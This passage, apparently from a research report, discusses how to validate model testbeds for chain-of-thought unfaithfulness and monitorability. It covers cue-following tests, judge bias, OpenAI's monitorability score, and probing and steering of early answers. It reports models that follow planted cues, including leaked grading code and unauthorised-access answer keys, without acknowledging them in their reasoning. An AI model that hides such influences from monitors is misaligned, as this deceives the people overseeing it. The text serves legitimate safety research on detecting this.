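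Matching the two accuracies directly is therefore better than matching size or the same-answer rate. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a testbed gets 40% of its questions right without reasoning and 85% with it, while the reference model gets 97% and 99% on the same questions. The experimenter should look for harder questions on which the reference model also scores about 40% and 85%. Averages can hide a mixture of very easy and very hard questions, so it helps to sample each question several times without reasoning, separate those the model usually gets right from those it rarely does, and compare the two models within each group. Shuffling the answer options for every sample controls for preferences for particular letters.

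The drawback is that the two models no longer answer the same questions. Reporting results on a shared set as well would show how much the choice of questions matters. Even a good match rules out only one explanation for a difference between the models. Lanham and colleagues found that the accuracy gained from reasoning poorly predicted how much the answers depended on the reasoning text. LogiQA was among the tasks where answers depended on the text most, yet reasoning added only one point of accuracy there.

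A fair comparison also has to account for reasoning length. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra writes much shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitorability looks far worse. OpenAI found that in several tests the gap largely closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long. But matching by length hides Astra's tendency to write little or no reasoning, which is part of how it behaves. A validation should report the comparison both at the settings people actually use and at equal lengths.

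Frontier models' need for written reasoning is also changing quickly. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models, and cites testing by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggests that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, links the ability to work without a chain of thought to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also argues that improvements in perplexity consistently make models more capable without written reasoning. A 2025 model may need written reasoning for a task that its successor can do without it, so the experimenter has to repeat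 the matching for each new reference model.

Outsiders can't do this properly for Astra. OpenAI measured Astra's performance with reasoning switched off, but has no current plans to make that setting available to anyone else.

### What closed models withhold

The missing setting is one of several limits on what outsiders can measure. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says the chain of thought is protected because competitors could train their own models on it. Users normally see the final response, a summary of the reasoning and any tool interactions. The table shows what each restriction rules out.

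| What the developer withholds | What an outsider can't do | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Count acknowledgements in the reasoning itself | Count them in summaries and final answers, and report them as such |
| Token probabilities | Measure small shifts in how likely each answer is | Sample the answer many times |
| Continuing an edited chain of thought | Cut the reasoning short, reword it, replace it or insert a mistake | None that is really comparable |
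| Weights and internal activity | Look inside the model for an answer that it has already settled on | Ask for an answer without reasoning, if the developer allows it |

Summaries and repeated sampling are imperfect substitutes for full reasoning and exact answer probabilities. A summary can leave out an admission that the full reasoning contains, so its absence from the summary is poor evidence that the model never made it. Sampling is noisy, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on 100 samples when the true probability is 50%. It also measures something slightly different, because each new sample from a closed model usually comes with new reasoning, whereas Lanham and colleagues could fix one chain of thought and read off the probability of every answer that might follow it.

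If an experimenter pastes an edited chain of thought into an ordinary prompt and asks the model to continue it, the model receives the text as something a user wrote and might trust it more or less than its own reasoning. If the testbed model continues its own edited reasoning while the reference model responds to what it sees as a user's, a difference between their outputs is weak evidence that they reason differently.

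Even invited evaluators get limited access. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

A large open-weight reasoning model avoids most of these problems because researchers can download it and run every check. Bentham and colleagues made this choice. They wanted to test the Anthropic models that Lanham and colleagues used, but Anthropic's public interface offered only one model size, and they couldn't confirm that it was one of the original models. The experiment also required inserting text partway through the model's output.

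If the claim is about open-weight reasoning models, no further argument is needed. If it is about a closed model, the open one is a stand-in, and the experimenter should test how closely the two match. Both should have had similar kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on long reasoning. They should also give similar results on everything an outsider can measure on both, such as accuracy and follow rate (how often adding a cue moves the model to the cued answer). Bentham and colleagues found different turning points for different model families, which is a reason not to assume that one family behaves like another.

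Errors can add up along this chain. If a testbed is within 10 points of the open model on some rate, and the open model is within 10 points of the closed one, the testbed could be 20 points from the closed model. When nobody can run a check on the closed model, the gap between the open and closed models is unknown, and the finding should be limited to the open model.

### Deciding how close is close enough

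Many comparisons conclude that two rates did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence of resemblance, because a small enough study will almost never find a significant difference. In an equivalence test, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match, and then has to show that the true difference is probably smaller.

The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely within the margin. This is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the testbed's rate is too high and one to rule out that it is too low.

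Here is an example with invented numbers. A testbed acknowledges the cue in 112 of the 400 cases in which it followed it (28%), and the reference model does so in 100 of 400 (25%). The difference is 3 points, and the interval is

$$0.03 \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{400}+\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.051,$$

or about −2 to 8 points. All of this lies within a margin of 10 points either way, so the models match by that standard. It doesn't lie within 5 points, so they fail a stricter test. That failure doesn't show that the rates differ by more than 5 points, only that the data can't rule it out.

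If the same rates came from about 50 cases each, the interval would widen to about −12 to 18 points. This interval includes zero but extends well past 10 points, so it provides evidence of neither a difference nor equivalence. An ordinary significance test would return "no significant difference" for both the large study and the small one.

The right margin depends on what the testbed is for, but a sensible upper limit is the gap between the reference model and the control model, the copy that had comparable training without the step that induces unfaithfulness. If the control acknowledges the cue 33% of the time, it is only 8 points from the reference model, and with enough data it would also pass a 10-point margin. Passing that margin therefore wouldn't show that the induced unfaithfulness resembles the reference model's.

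A margin in percentage points can be meaningless for rare behaviour. In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra received serious flags on 34 of 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 73. These rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a 1-point margin would count the models as equivalent, although Sol's rate is about twice Astra's. A limit on the ratio of the two rates would work better here.

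Narrower margins require more data. If both true rates are 25%, an experimenter needs roughly 320 cases per model for an 80% chance of passing a 10-point margin, and about 1,300 for a 5-point margin. If the true rates are 28% and 25%, the 5-point margin requires around 6,000. Only cases in which the model followed the cue count, so a 20% follow rate would require five times as many prompts. When cues rarely work, it may be better not to report a result. OpenAI omits results from its hint-style tests if fewer than 10% of instances show a detectable effect.

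Repeated samples of the same question aren't fully independent. If the 400 cases for each model came from 20 questions sampled 20 times each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question, they would carry about as much information as 138 independent cases. The interval in the example would then run from about −6 to 12 points, which extends beyond even the 10-point margin. Similarly, the arithmetic models in the testbed could end in different phases with different random seeds, so a claim about the training recipe needs several trained copies.

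## Measuring whether models acknowledge a cue they followed

The most common test of faithfulness is to plant a cue in a prompt, check whether it changed the model's answer, and then see whether the model acknowledges the cue in its reasoning. The test needs only the model's text, so researchers can run it on almost any model that writes in ordinary language, though less reliably on closed ones. But the result depends on which cue the experimenter plants, which text counts as reasoning, and who decides whether the model acknowledged the cue.

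### The procedure

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) popularised the approach before reasoning models existed. It compared models' responses to similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an authority. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the final answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned it.

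Later experiments usually go like this:

1. Ask the model each question without a cue and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model moved to the cued answer.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue's influence.

If $h$ is the cued answer, $a_0$ the answer without the cue and $a_1$ the answer with it, the two rates are

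$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{\#(a_0 \neq h,\; a_1 = h)}{\#(a_0 \neq h)}, \qquad \text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\#(a_0 \neq h,\; a_1 = h,\; \text{cue acknowledged})}{\#(a_0 \neq h,\; a_1 = h)}.$$

Some researchers divide the first by all cued runs, including those in which the model had already chosen the cued answer. This matters little when the cue is wrong but a lot when it is right, so the testbed and the reference model need the same denominator.

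We need to measure both how often a model follows a cue and how often it then acknowledges the cue, because models that differ widely on both can have similar rates of unacknowledged cue-following. In *Lie to Me*, Young gave each of 12 open-weight models 498 questions with each of five written cues, or 2,490 cued runs per model. Qwen3.5-27B followed the cue in 1,308 runs (53%) and acknowledged it in 68.3% of those. Seed-1.6-Flash followed it in 612 runs (25%) and acknowledged it in 39.7% of those. Qwen therefore followed the cue without acknowledging it in about 415 runs (17% of the total), and Seed did so in about 369 (15%).

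Models also rank differently on the two rates. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models and found that Gemini 3 Flash followed simple cues most often but concealed them at about the average rate. GPT-5.5, which followed cues only moderately often, had the highest concealment rate.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Models sometimes change their answers without any cue. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions with no cue either time (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). Of the 52 questions it got wrong on the first run, it got 16 right on the second. If the second prompt had contained a cue to the correct answer, an experimenter would have counted all 16 as cue-following, and probably as unfaithful too, since the model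 would have had no reason to mention a cue it hadn't used.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, correct for this by assuming that chance changes land evenly on all the available options. Suppose a share $p$ of cases moves to the cued answer and a share $q$ moves to one of the other options. With $n$ options, $n-2$ of them are neither the original answer nor the cued one, so chance should account for about $q/(n-2)$ of the moves to the cued answer. The share of cue-following cases that the cue really caused, $\alpha$, and the corrected acknowledgement rate are then

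$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}, \qquad A_{\text{corrected}} = \min\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha},\, 1\right),$$

where $A$ is the raw rate. To take invented numbers, if there are four options, 30% of cases move to the cued answer and 10% move elsewhere, chance explains 5 of the 30 points and $\alpha$ is 0.83. A raw acknowledgement rate of 25% becomes 30%.

The assumption of evenness is reasonable for a wrong cue but poor for a correct one, because a model that reconsiders a question tends to move towards the right answer. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that with no cue present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected its own wrong answers about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%.

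A better remedy is to keep only questions that the model reliably gets wrong. METR used questions that each model had failed in all ten attempts, and replaced multiple choice with answers that could be any positive integer, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely. Sampling from a small testbed model takes so little compute that researchers can run every question many times with and without the cue and measure its effect directly.

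### Rates for reasoning models

Chen and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Their six cues were:

- a user or professor who favours an answer
- an earlier turn in which the model itself appears to have given that answer
- a black square next to the cued option, as in a series of worked examples
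- made-up metadata that lists the answer
- a piece of grading code that reveals it
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

Anthropic reported that, in its experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged across cue types. Later papers sometimes quote these averages as rates for a particular kind of cue. Chains of thought that omitted the cue were substantially longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also tended to acknowledge the cue less often on harder questions.

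Chen and colleagues then gave an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct results. The acknowledgement rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it acknowledged the cue less than 2% of the time. This could be a useful way to build a testbed, since the model wasn't directly trained on misleading reasoning.

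Young reports mostly higher rates for open-weight models, at 69.7% overall and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but his cues are more explicit. For example, the professor in his cue is an expert in the question's subject, and his unauthorised-access cue includes an instruction to use the information rather than leaving the choice to the model. He also used a different judge and possibly a later version of R1, so the gap between 39% and 74.8% is not good evidence that the model changed.

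Newer frontier models still follow cues, although Anthropic's system cards for some 2025 models described this kind of test as no longer informative because the models had largely stopped using the cues. The Redwood post covers 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them followed some wrong cues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong opinion, but it followed the black squares on 24% of eligible questions and the leaked grading code even more often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues at some of the highest rates and rarely acknowledged them, whereas GPT-5 was fairly open about the cues it followed.

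That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters could see only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, and a change in how OpenAI writes summaries could produce the same drop. An automated research system did most of the work, and the person who directed it is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

### How the judge moves the rate

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cue-following cases. A keyword search alone found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Passing the cases it missed to a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case by itself, gave 69.7%. The differences were much larger for some cues:

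| Cue | Cases | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(Young also breaks down the keyword-only results by cue, but those figures imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%, so at least one of the two must be wrong.)

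Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked whether the reasoning depends on the cue, answers no. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the cue, so its claim that it reached B through its own analysis is probably inaccurate. A mention may still be enough to alert a human reader to the professor's influence.

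For each case, an experimenter can record separately whether the reasoning mentions the cue and whether it attributes the answer to the cue, rather than choosing one measure. The judge prompt in the Redwood post already does this.

Changing the judge can also reorder the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the keywords and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the panel method gives an acknowledgment rate of 94.8%, 20 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 gives. The Redwood experimenters had both Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and Claude Opus 4.8 judge R1's reasoning. The older judge's rate was close to the 39% that Chen and colleagues published, and the newer judge's was far higher. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement about R1 comes from the judges. But R1 also followed wrong cues far less often in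 the Redwood experiment than Chen and colleagues had reported, which a change of judge can't explain.

A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still be poor at detecting acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava used a 20-billion-parameter judge that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the cases contained an acknowledgement, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with their labels about 84% of the time.

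A validation must use the same judge and prompt on both models, but that is not enough, because the judge may make different errors on each. If both models truly acknowledge the cue in 40% of cases, but the judge misses 30% of acknowledgements in the testbed model's clumsier prose and 5% in the reference model's, the measured rates will be 28% for the testbed model and 38% for the reference model. The experimenter should therefore label a sample from each model by hand and report the judge's error rates for each.

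### Reasoning text and answer text

Reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and the answer that users see, and they can acknowledge a cue in one but not the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where the model had given the cued answer. Both texts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%.

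OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the largest gap between reasoning and answers, mentioning the cue in 93.0% of its reasoning and 0.0% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1's rates were closer, at 95.5% and 72.5%. Someone who reads only final answers could therefore find gpt-oss-120b indistinguishable from a testbed model that never mentions the cue, even in its reasoning.

These estimates of acknowledgement are generous because the search terms can match by accident. The terms for the earlier-answer cue include "consistent", so a model that calls an option consistent with the data would count as mentioning the cue. Accidental matches are also more likely in reasoning than in answers, because reasoning is usually much longer. Still, they seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as gpt-oss-120b's.

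A small model trained to write a few reasoning steps and then an answer letter has no real equivalent of the reference model's user-facing explanation, so its acknowledgement rate should be compared only with the rate in the reference model's reasoning. Some judges make this comparison impossible afterwards because they score the reasoning and the visible response together. The Redwood prompt also treats the two as one chain of thought, although it asks the judge to record where the acknowledgement appeared.

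### Correct cues and cues that take work to use

All 30 models in the Redwood post acknowledged wrong cues more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap is an artefact, since a model that appears to follow a correct cue may have solved the problem itself. When the experimenters removed questions that the model sometimes got right without a cue (about 41% of the data), the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap. One plausible reason for the remaining gap is that the model can justify a correct answer with sound arguments, while a wrong cue often conflicts with the reasoning it has already written.

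*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found an even larger difference on 445 logic puzzles. R1 reported strong harmful cues 94.6% of the time but helpful cues less than 2% of the time. A helpful cue may match the answer a model would have reached anyway, which leaves little to report. However, R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful cue, so the cue affected its reasoning even though R1 almost never mentioned it. A test that looks only for changed answers would miss such an effect.

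Some cues also take more work to use than others. METR wrote 131 cues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to brainteasers and arithmetic hidden in emails or code, and measured how well each model could decode them without writing any reasoning. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a cue, it nearly always showed there how it did so. Across 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the cue.

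That result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which counts a model as faithful if it shows the decoding steps, even if it never writes that they came from a cue. When METR required models to mention the cue, they were not reliably faithful even on the difficult cues. METR also needed a rather unnatural prompt to make the models follow cues consistently, and that prompt may encourage them to write about the cue.

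Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern without that prompt. They measured how often each model followed a cue silently, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no cue present. For simple cues, the difference ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For cues that required a calculation, it was at most about 5 points for any model. The low figures for these complex cues could mean that models can't use them silently, or only that models usually ignore them. In another experiment with more kinds of complex cue, models often wrote out how they decoded the cue even when they could have decoded it without writing anything.

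The same cue can be easier for some models to decode than for others. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode cues based on multiplying large numbers, but most of the other models could not. If a testbed model has to write out a calculation that the reference model does internally, it will reveal the cue more often for that reason alone. The experimenter should therefore measure both how well each model answers the question and how well it decodes the cue without written reasoning.

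### OpenAI's intervention tests

To produce OpenAI's monitorability figures, Guan, Wang and colleagues (*Monitoring Monitorability*) sample the model many times with and without the cue, instead of trying to decide which individual answers the cue caused. They always tell the monitor that the model received the cue, even when it didn't, so that the instructions can't reveal the right verdict.

Let $X$ be 1 if the prompt contains the cue, $Y$ be 1 if the model gives the cued answer, and $Z$ be 1 if the monitor attributes the answer to the cue. The smallest share of cued answers that the cue must have caused is

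$$R = \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0)}{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)}.$$

In the paper's example, a model guesses among four options without a cue, so it picks the cued one 25% of the time. With the cue, it follows the cue 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it gives the cued answer 85% of the time. $R$ is therefore $0.60/0.85$, or about 71%, although the cue produced 94% of those answers ($0.80/0.85$).

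The score, g-mean², takes its name from the geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which it squares. For intervention tests it becomes

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{P(Z{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Y{=}1)}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{1} \times \text{TNR}_{0}},$$

where $\text{TNR}_1$ is how often the monitor correctly stays silent when the model ignored the cue, and $\text{TNR}_0$ is how often it does so when there was no cue. Because both kinds of error lower the score, a monitor can't do well by blaming the cue every time. The score also doesn't depend directly on how common cue-following is, which matters when two models have different follow rates. F1, a standard score for classifiers, lacks that property.

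However, using the smallest possible share makes the test lenient. In the example above, a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the cue produced and still get full marks for sensitivity. The test is even more lenient for weak cues. If a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 30% to 31%, the monitor has to flag only one in 31 of those answers for full marks. A monitor that flips a coin would score 0.25 on ordinary tests, but this formula gives it about 0.35 in the paper's example and 0.5 whenever $R$ is at most a half.

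Guan and colleagues therefore excluded questions where the cue had no positive effect, and advised using cues with strong effects and answers that are hard to guess. They also wrote cases where the model mentions the cue and gives the cued answer but doesn't depend on the cue, to check that the monitor wasn't simply flagging every response that did both. The monitor rarely flagged these cases.

Filtering can leave few questions, and different ones for each model, so two models' scores on the same test may not be comparable. Critics outside OpenAI ran into this when they tried the cue tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Only 16% to 24% of the questions in two of the datasets showed a strong enough effect to keep, and 3% to 5% in a third, and the questions kept differed between models. The problem is especially relevant to validation because many testbeds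 are about the size of these models. A fair comparison would also report g-mean² on the questions that pass the filter for both models, if enough do.

The critics also object that the cue tests measure how well a model communicates what influenced it, which may reveal little about whether a monitor would catch harmful behaviour. This matters less for a testbed meant to study unacknowledged influences in general, but a testbed for misbehaviour monitors would also need to match the reference model on other tests.

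### Whether silence about a cue is unfaithful

The objection that silence about a cue may only show that the text is incomplete has some experimental support. Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a cue could raise the probability $p_h$ of the cued answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

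Here $x$ and $x_h$ are the prompts without and with the cue, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the chains of thought the model wrote for each. The direct effect is what happens when the cue is added but the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is what happens when the prompt has no cue but the model is given $c_h$, the reasoning it wrote with the cue.

When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, although their reasoning never acknowledged the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata, while the indirect effect was larger for black squares. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, meaning that its reasoning made the cued answer less likely once the metadata was removed.

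Their other evidence is weaker. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* cue-following chains acknowledges the cue. For Gemma-3-4B, when the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% at 16 chains. They take the steady rise as a sign that much of the silence is incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, but the chance would rise with more chains whatever caused the silence. If a model acknowledged the cue at random in 10% of chains, there would be an 81% chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 chains, yet a reader who saw a single chain would still find no acknowledgement 90% of the time.

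A cue can affect the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning, so a model's failure to mention the cue doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. That doesn't make the reasoning an adequate explanation of the answer, though. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for option C that it wouldn't otherwise have written, and those arguments produce the answer. The text is part of the cause, but a reader can't learn from it that the professor's opinion mattered. Such reasoning meets Barez and colleagues' requirement that the answer depend on the text, but not their requirement of disclosure. A model can also mention a cue that had no effect on its answer.

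It is therefore best to report the acknowledgement rate itself rather than convert it into a percentage of unfaithful reasoning. If the experimenter can edit both models' reasoning, measuring the cue's direct and indirect effects would show whether it affects the answer through the written reasoning in one model but independently of it in the other.

### What a testbed has to reproduce

An average acknowledgement rate is a poor target for a testbed because rates can vary widely between types of cue. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged cues 68.3% of the time on average, but its rate was 24.2% for a professor's opinion and 96.4% for the grading-system cue. A testbed that acknowledged every type of cue 68% of the time would match the average but be off by about 44 points on the first and 28 on the second. Which of two models acknowledges cues more often can also depend on the type of cue. In Chen and colleagues'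 results, DeepSeek-R1 had a higher average rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for the group of cues that includes unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%.

The average also depends on the mixture of cues. Young pools all cue-following cases, so cues that models follow more often have more weight. The grading-system and unauthorised-access cues account for 59% of the cases. Weighting the five written cues equally would lower his overall rate from 69.7% to about 63%. A testbed and a reference model can therefore have identical rates for every cue but different pooled averages, if they follow the cues in different proportions.

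The profile should therefore give the follow rate and the acknowledgement rate for each type of cue, separately for correct and wrong cues and for reasoning and answer text. The same equivalence margins should be set in advance for each combination. Some combinations will have too few cases to judge. In Young's data, the earlier-answer cue changed only 650 answers across 12 models, or about 54 per model. The profile should mark such combinations as untested rather than merge them with results for a cue that behaves differently.

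Cue types that were not used to build the testbed deserve the most weight. A model trained to leave a professor out of its reasoning will do so because of that training, and changing the number of training examples may be enough to match the reference model's rate for that cue. Results from Guan and colleagues suggest that such training has narrow effects. They rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for not writing about three specific topics, including reward hacking, and its monitorability fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations. If a testbed trained on one cue also matches the reference model's pattern across metadata, grading code and earlier answers, that is much better evidence of resemblance than a close match on the trained cue.

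## Testing whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

An acknowledgement rate doesn't measure when a model's answer became fixed, so answer locking needs separate tests. In the first of two main tests, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the reasoning starts. In the second, they push the internal activity in the direction the probe has found and see whether the answer flips. Both tests require the model's weights, so researchers have to use an open-weight stand-in when the reference model is closed.

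### Predicting the answer from internal activity

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applies both tests to five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

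As a transformer processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model had not yet written anything. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

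$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The resulting probe is a direction in the model's activations that points from "no" towards "yes". To predict the model's answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely its activations on that question lined up with this direction. They also randomised which answer was option A, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

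They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models and the average change in accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
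|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1 point |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0 points |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | +9 points |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +10 points |

Cox and colleagues note that answers were generally harder to predict on tasks where reasoning helped more, and suggest that models work out Logical Deduction answers during the reasoning. This is plausible, but the pattern has exceptions. Reasoning helped about equally on the sports and logic tasks, yet the probes predicted answers much better on sports. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most predictable answers. So even if a testbed matches a reference model's accuracy both with and without reasoning, the two may still differ in how firmly their answers are fixed before the reasoning.

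### Steering the model towards the other answer

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the answer. To find out whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activations as the model wrote:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, in the layer where the probe worked best, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Positive values push towards "yes" and negative values towards "no". The experiments used strengths of up to 20 on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

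Any large push might disrupt a model so much that it guesses, and guessing on yes/no questions would change its answer about half the time. The baseline was therefore an equally strong push in random directions at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. Pushing along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than this baseline, usually by a wide margin. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

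This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had settled on the answer in advance. Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, so part of the effect may be a bias towards one answer word. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer. They also left the activations at the last prompt token unchanged, although the probe had found the early answer there. Changing only those activations, then letting the model write without further steering, would test more directly whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written.

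When steering produced a wrong answer, two faults appeared in the reasoning:

- **Confabulation.** The model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. In one case, a model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- **Non-entailment.** The premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement that limes were the cheapest to be implausible.

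Cox and colleagues use these faults to argue against two other explanations. They take confabulation as a sign that steering hadn't simply broken the model's ability to reason, because the false premise fits the conclusion. Non-entailment suggests that steering didn't work only by changing the written argument, which still supported the old answer.

However, many responses had both faults at once. In a random sample of 200, the AI judge labeled 108 as having both, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. (It labeled the other five as sound reasoning, presumably by mistake, since all the answers were wrong.) When it judged the same responses again, 81.5% of its labels stayed the same. Responses with both faults became relatively more common as the steering got stronger, so strong steering probably does damage reasoning.

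A comparison of these faults across two models should therefore use the weakest push that flips enough answers. The same $\alpha$ also produces pushes of different sizes in the two models, because $\mathbf{w}$ has a different length in each. It is better to express the push's size relative to the typical size of each model's activations, and to report how many more answers it flips than random pushes of the same size.

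### A reasoning model that steering barely affected

Cox and colleagues repeated both tests on one reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and got very different results. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms and was considerably lower on the other three tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did, even on Anachronisms.

They suggest that reasoning models work out most answers within the chain of thought, perhaps because reinforcement learning has made the written tokens more important. They concede that the method may also have been too crude for this model. Intervening in one layer might have little lasting effect on a model that writes at length and rechecks its work. One reasoning model isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

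This result matters because many testbeds start from an instruction-tuned model. If Cox and colleagues' results are typical, early answers in such a testbed will be easy to predict and flip, while those in a reference model like gpt-oss-20b will be only partly predictable and will hardly flip. A tool that removes early answers could therefore work well on the testbed and do nothing for the reference model.

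The experimenter should also run both tests on the control model. An instruction-tuned model's answers may be predictable before anyone trains it to reason unfaithfully, in which case that training did not cause a high AUC in the testbed.

### Why a predictable answer may not be settled

Activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so they are essentially the same every time a model attempts the same question. If 12 of 20 attempts end in "yes" and 8 in "no", the model can't have fixed its answer before it started writing, though it may have been leaning towards "yes". Repeated sampling therefore puts an upper limit on how strongly the answer is fixed in advance, and it works on closed models too. It doesn't provide a lower limit, because sound reasoning that reliably reaches the same conclusion also gives consistent answers.

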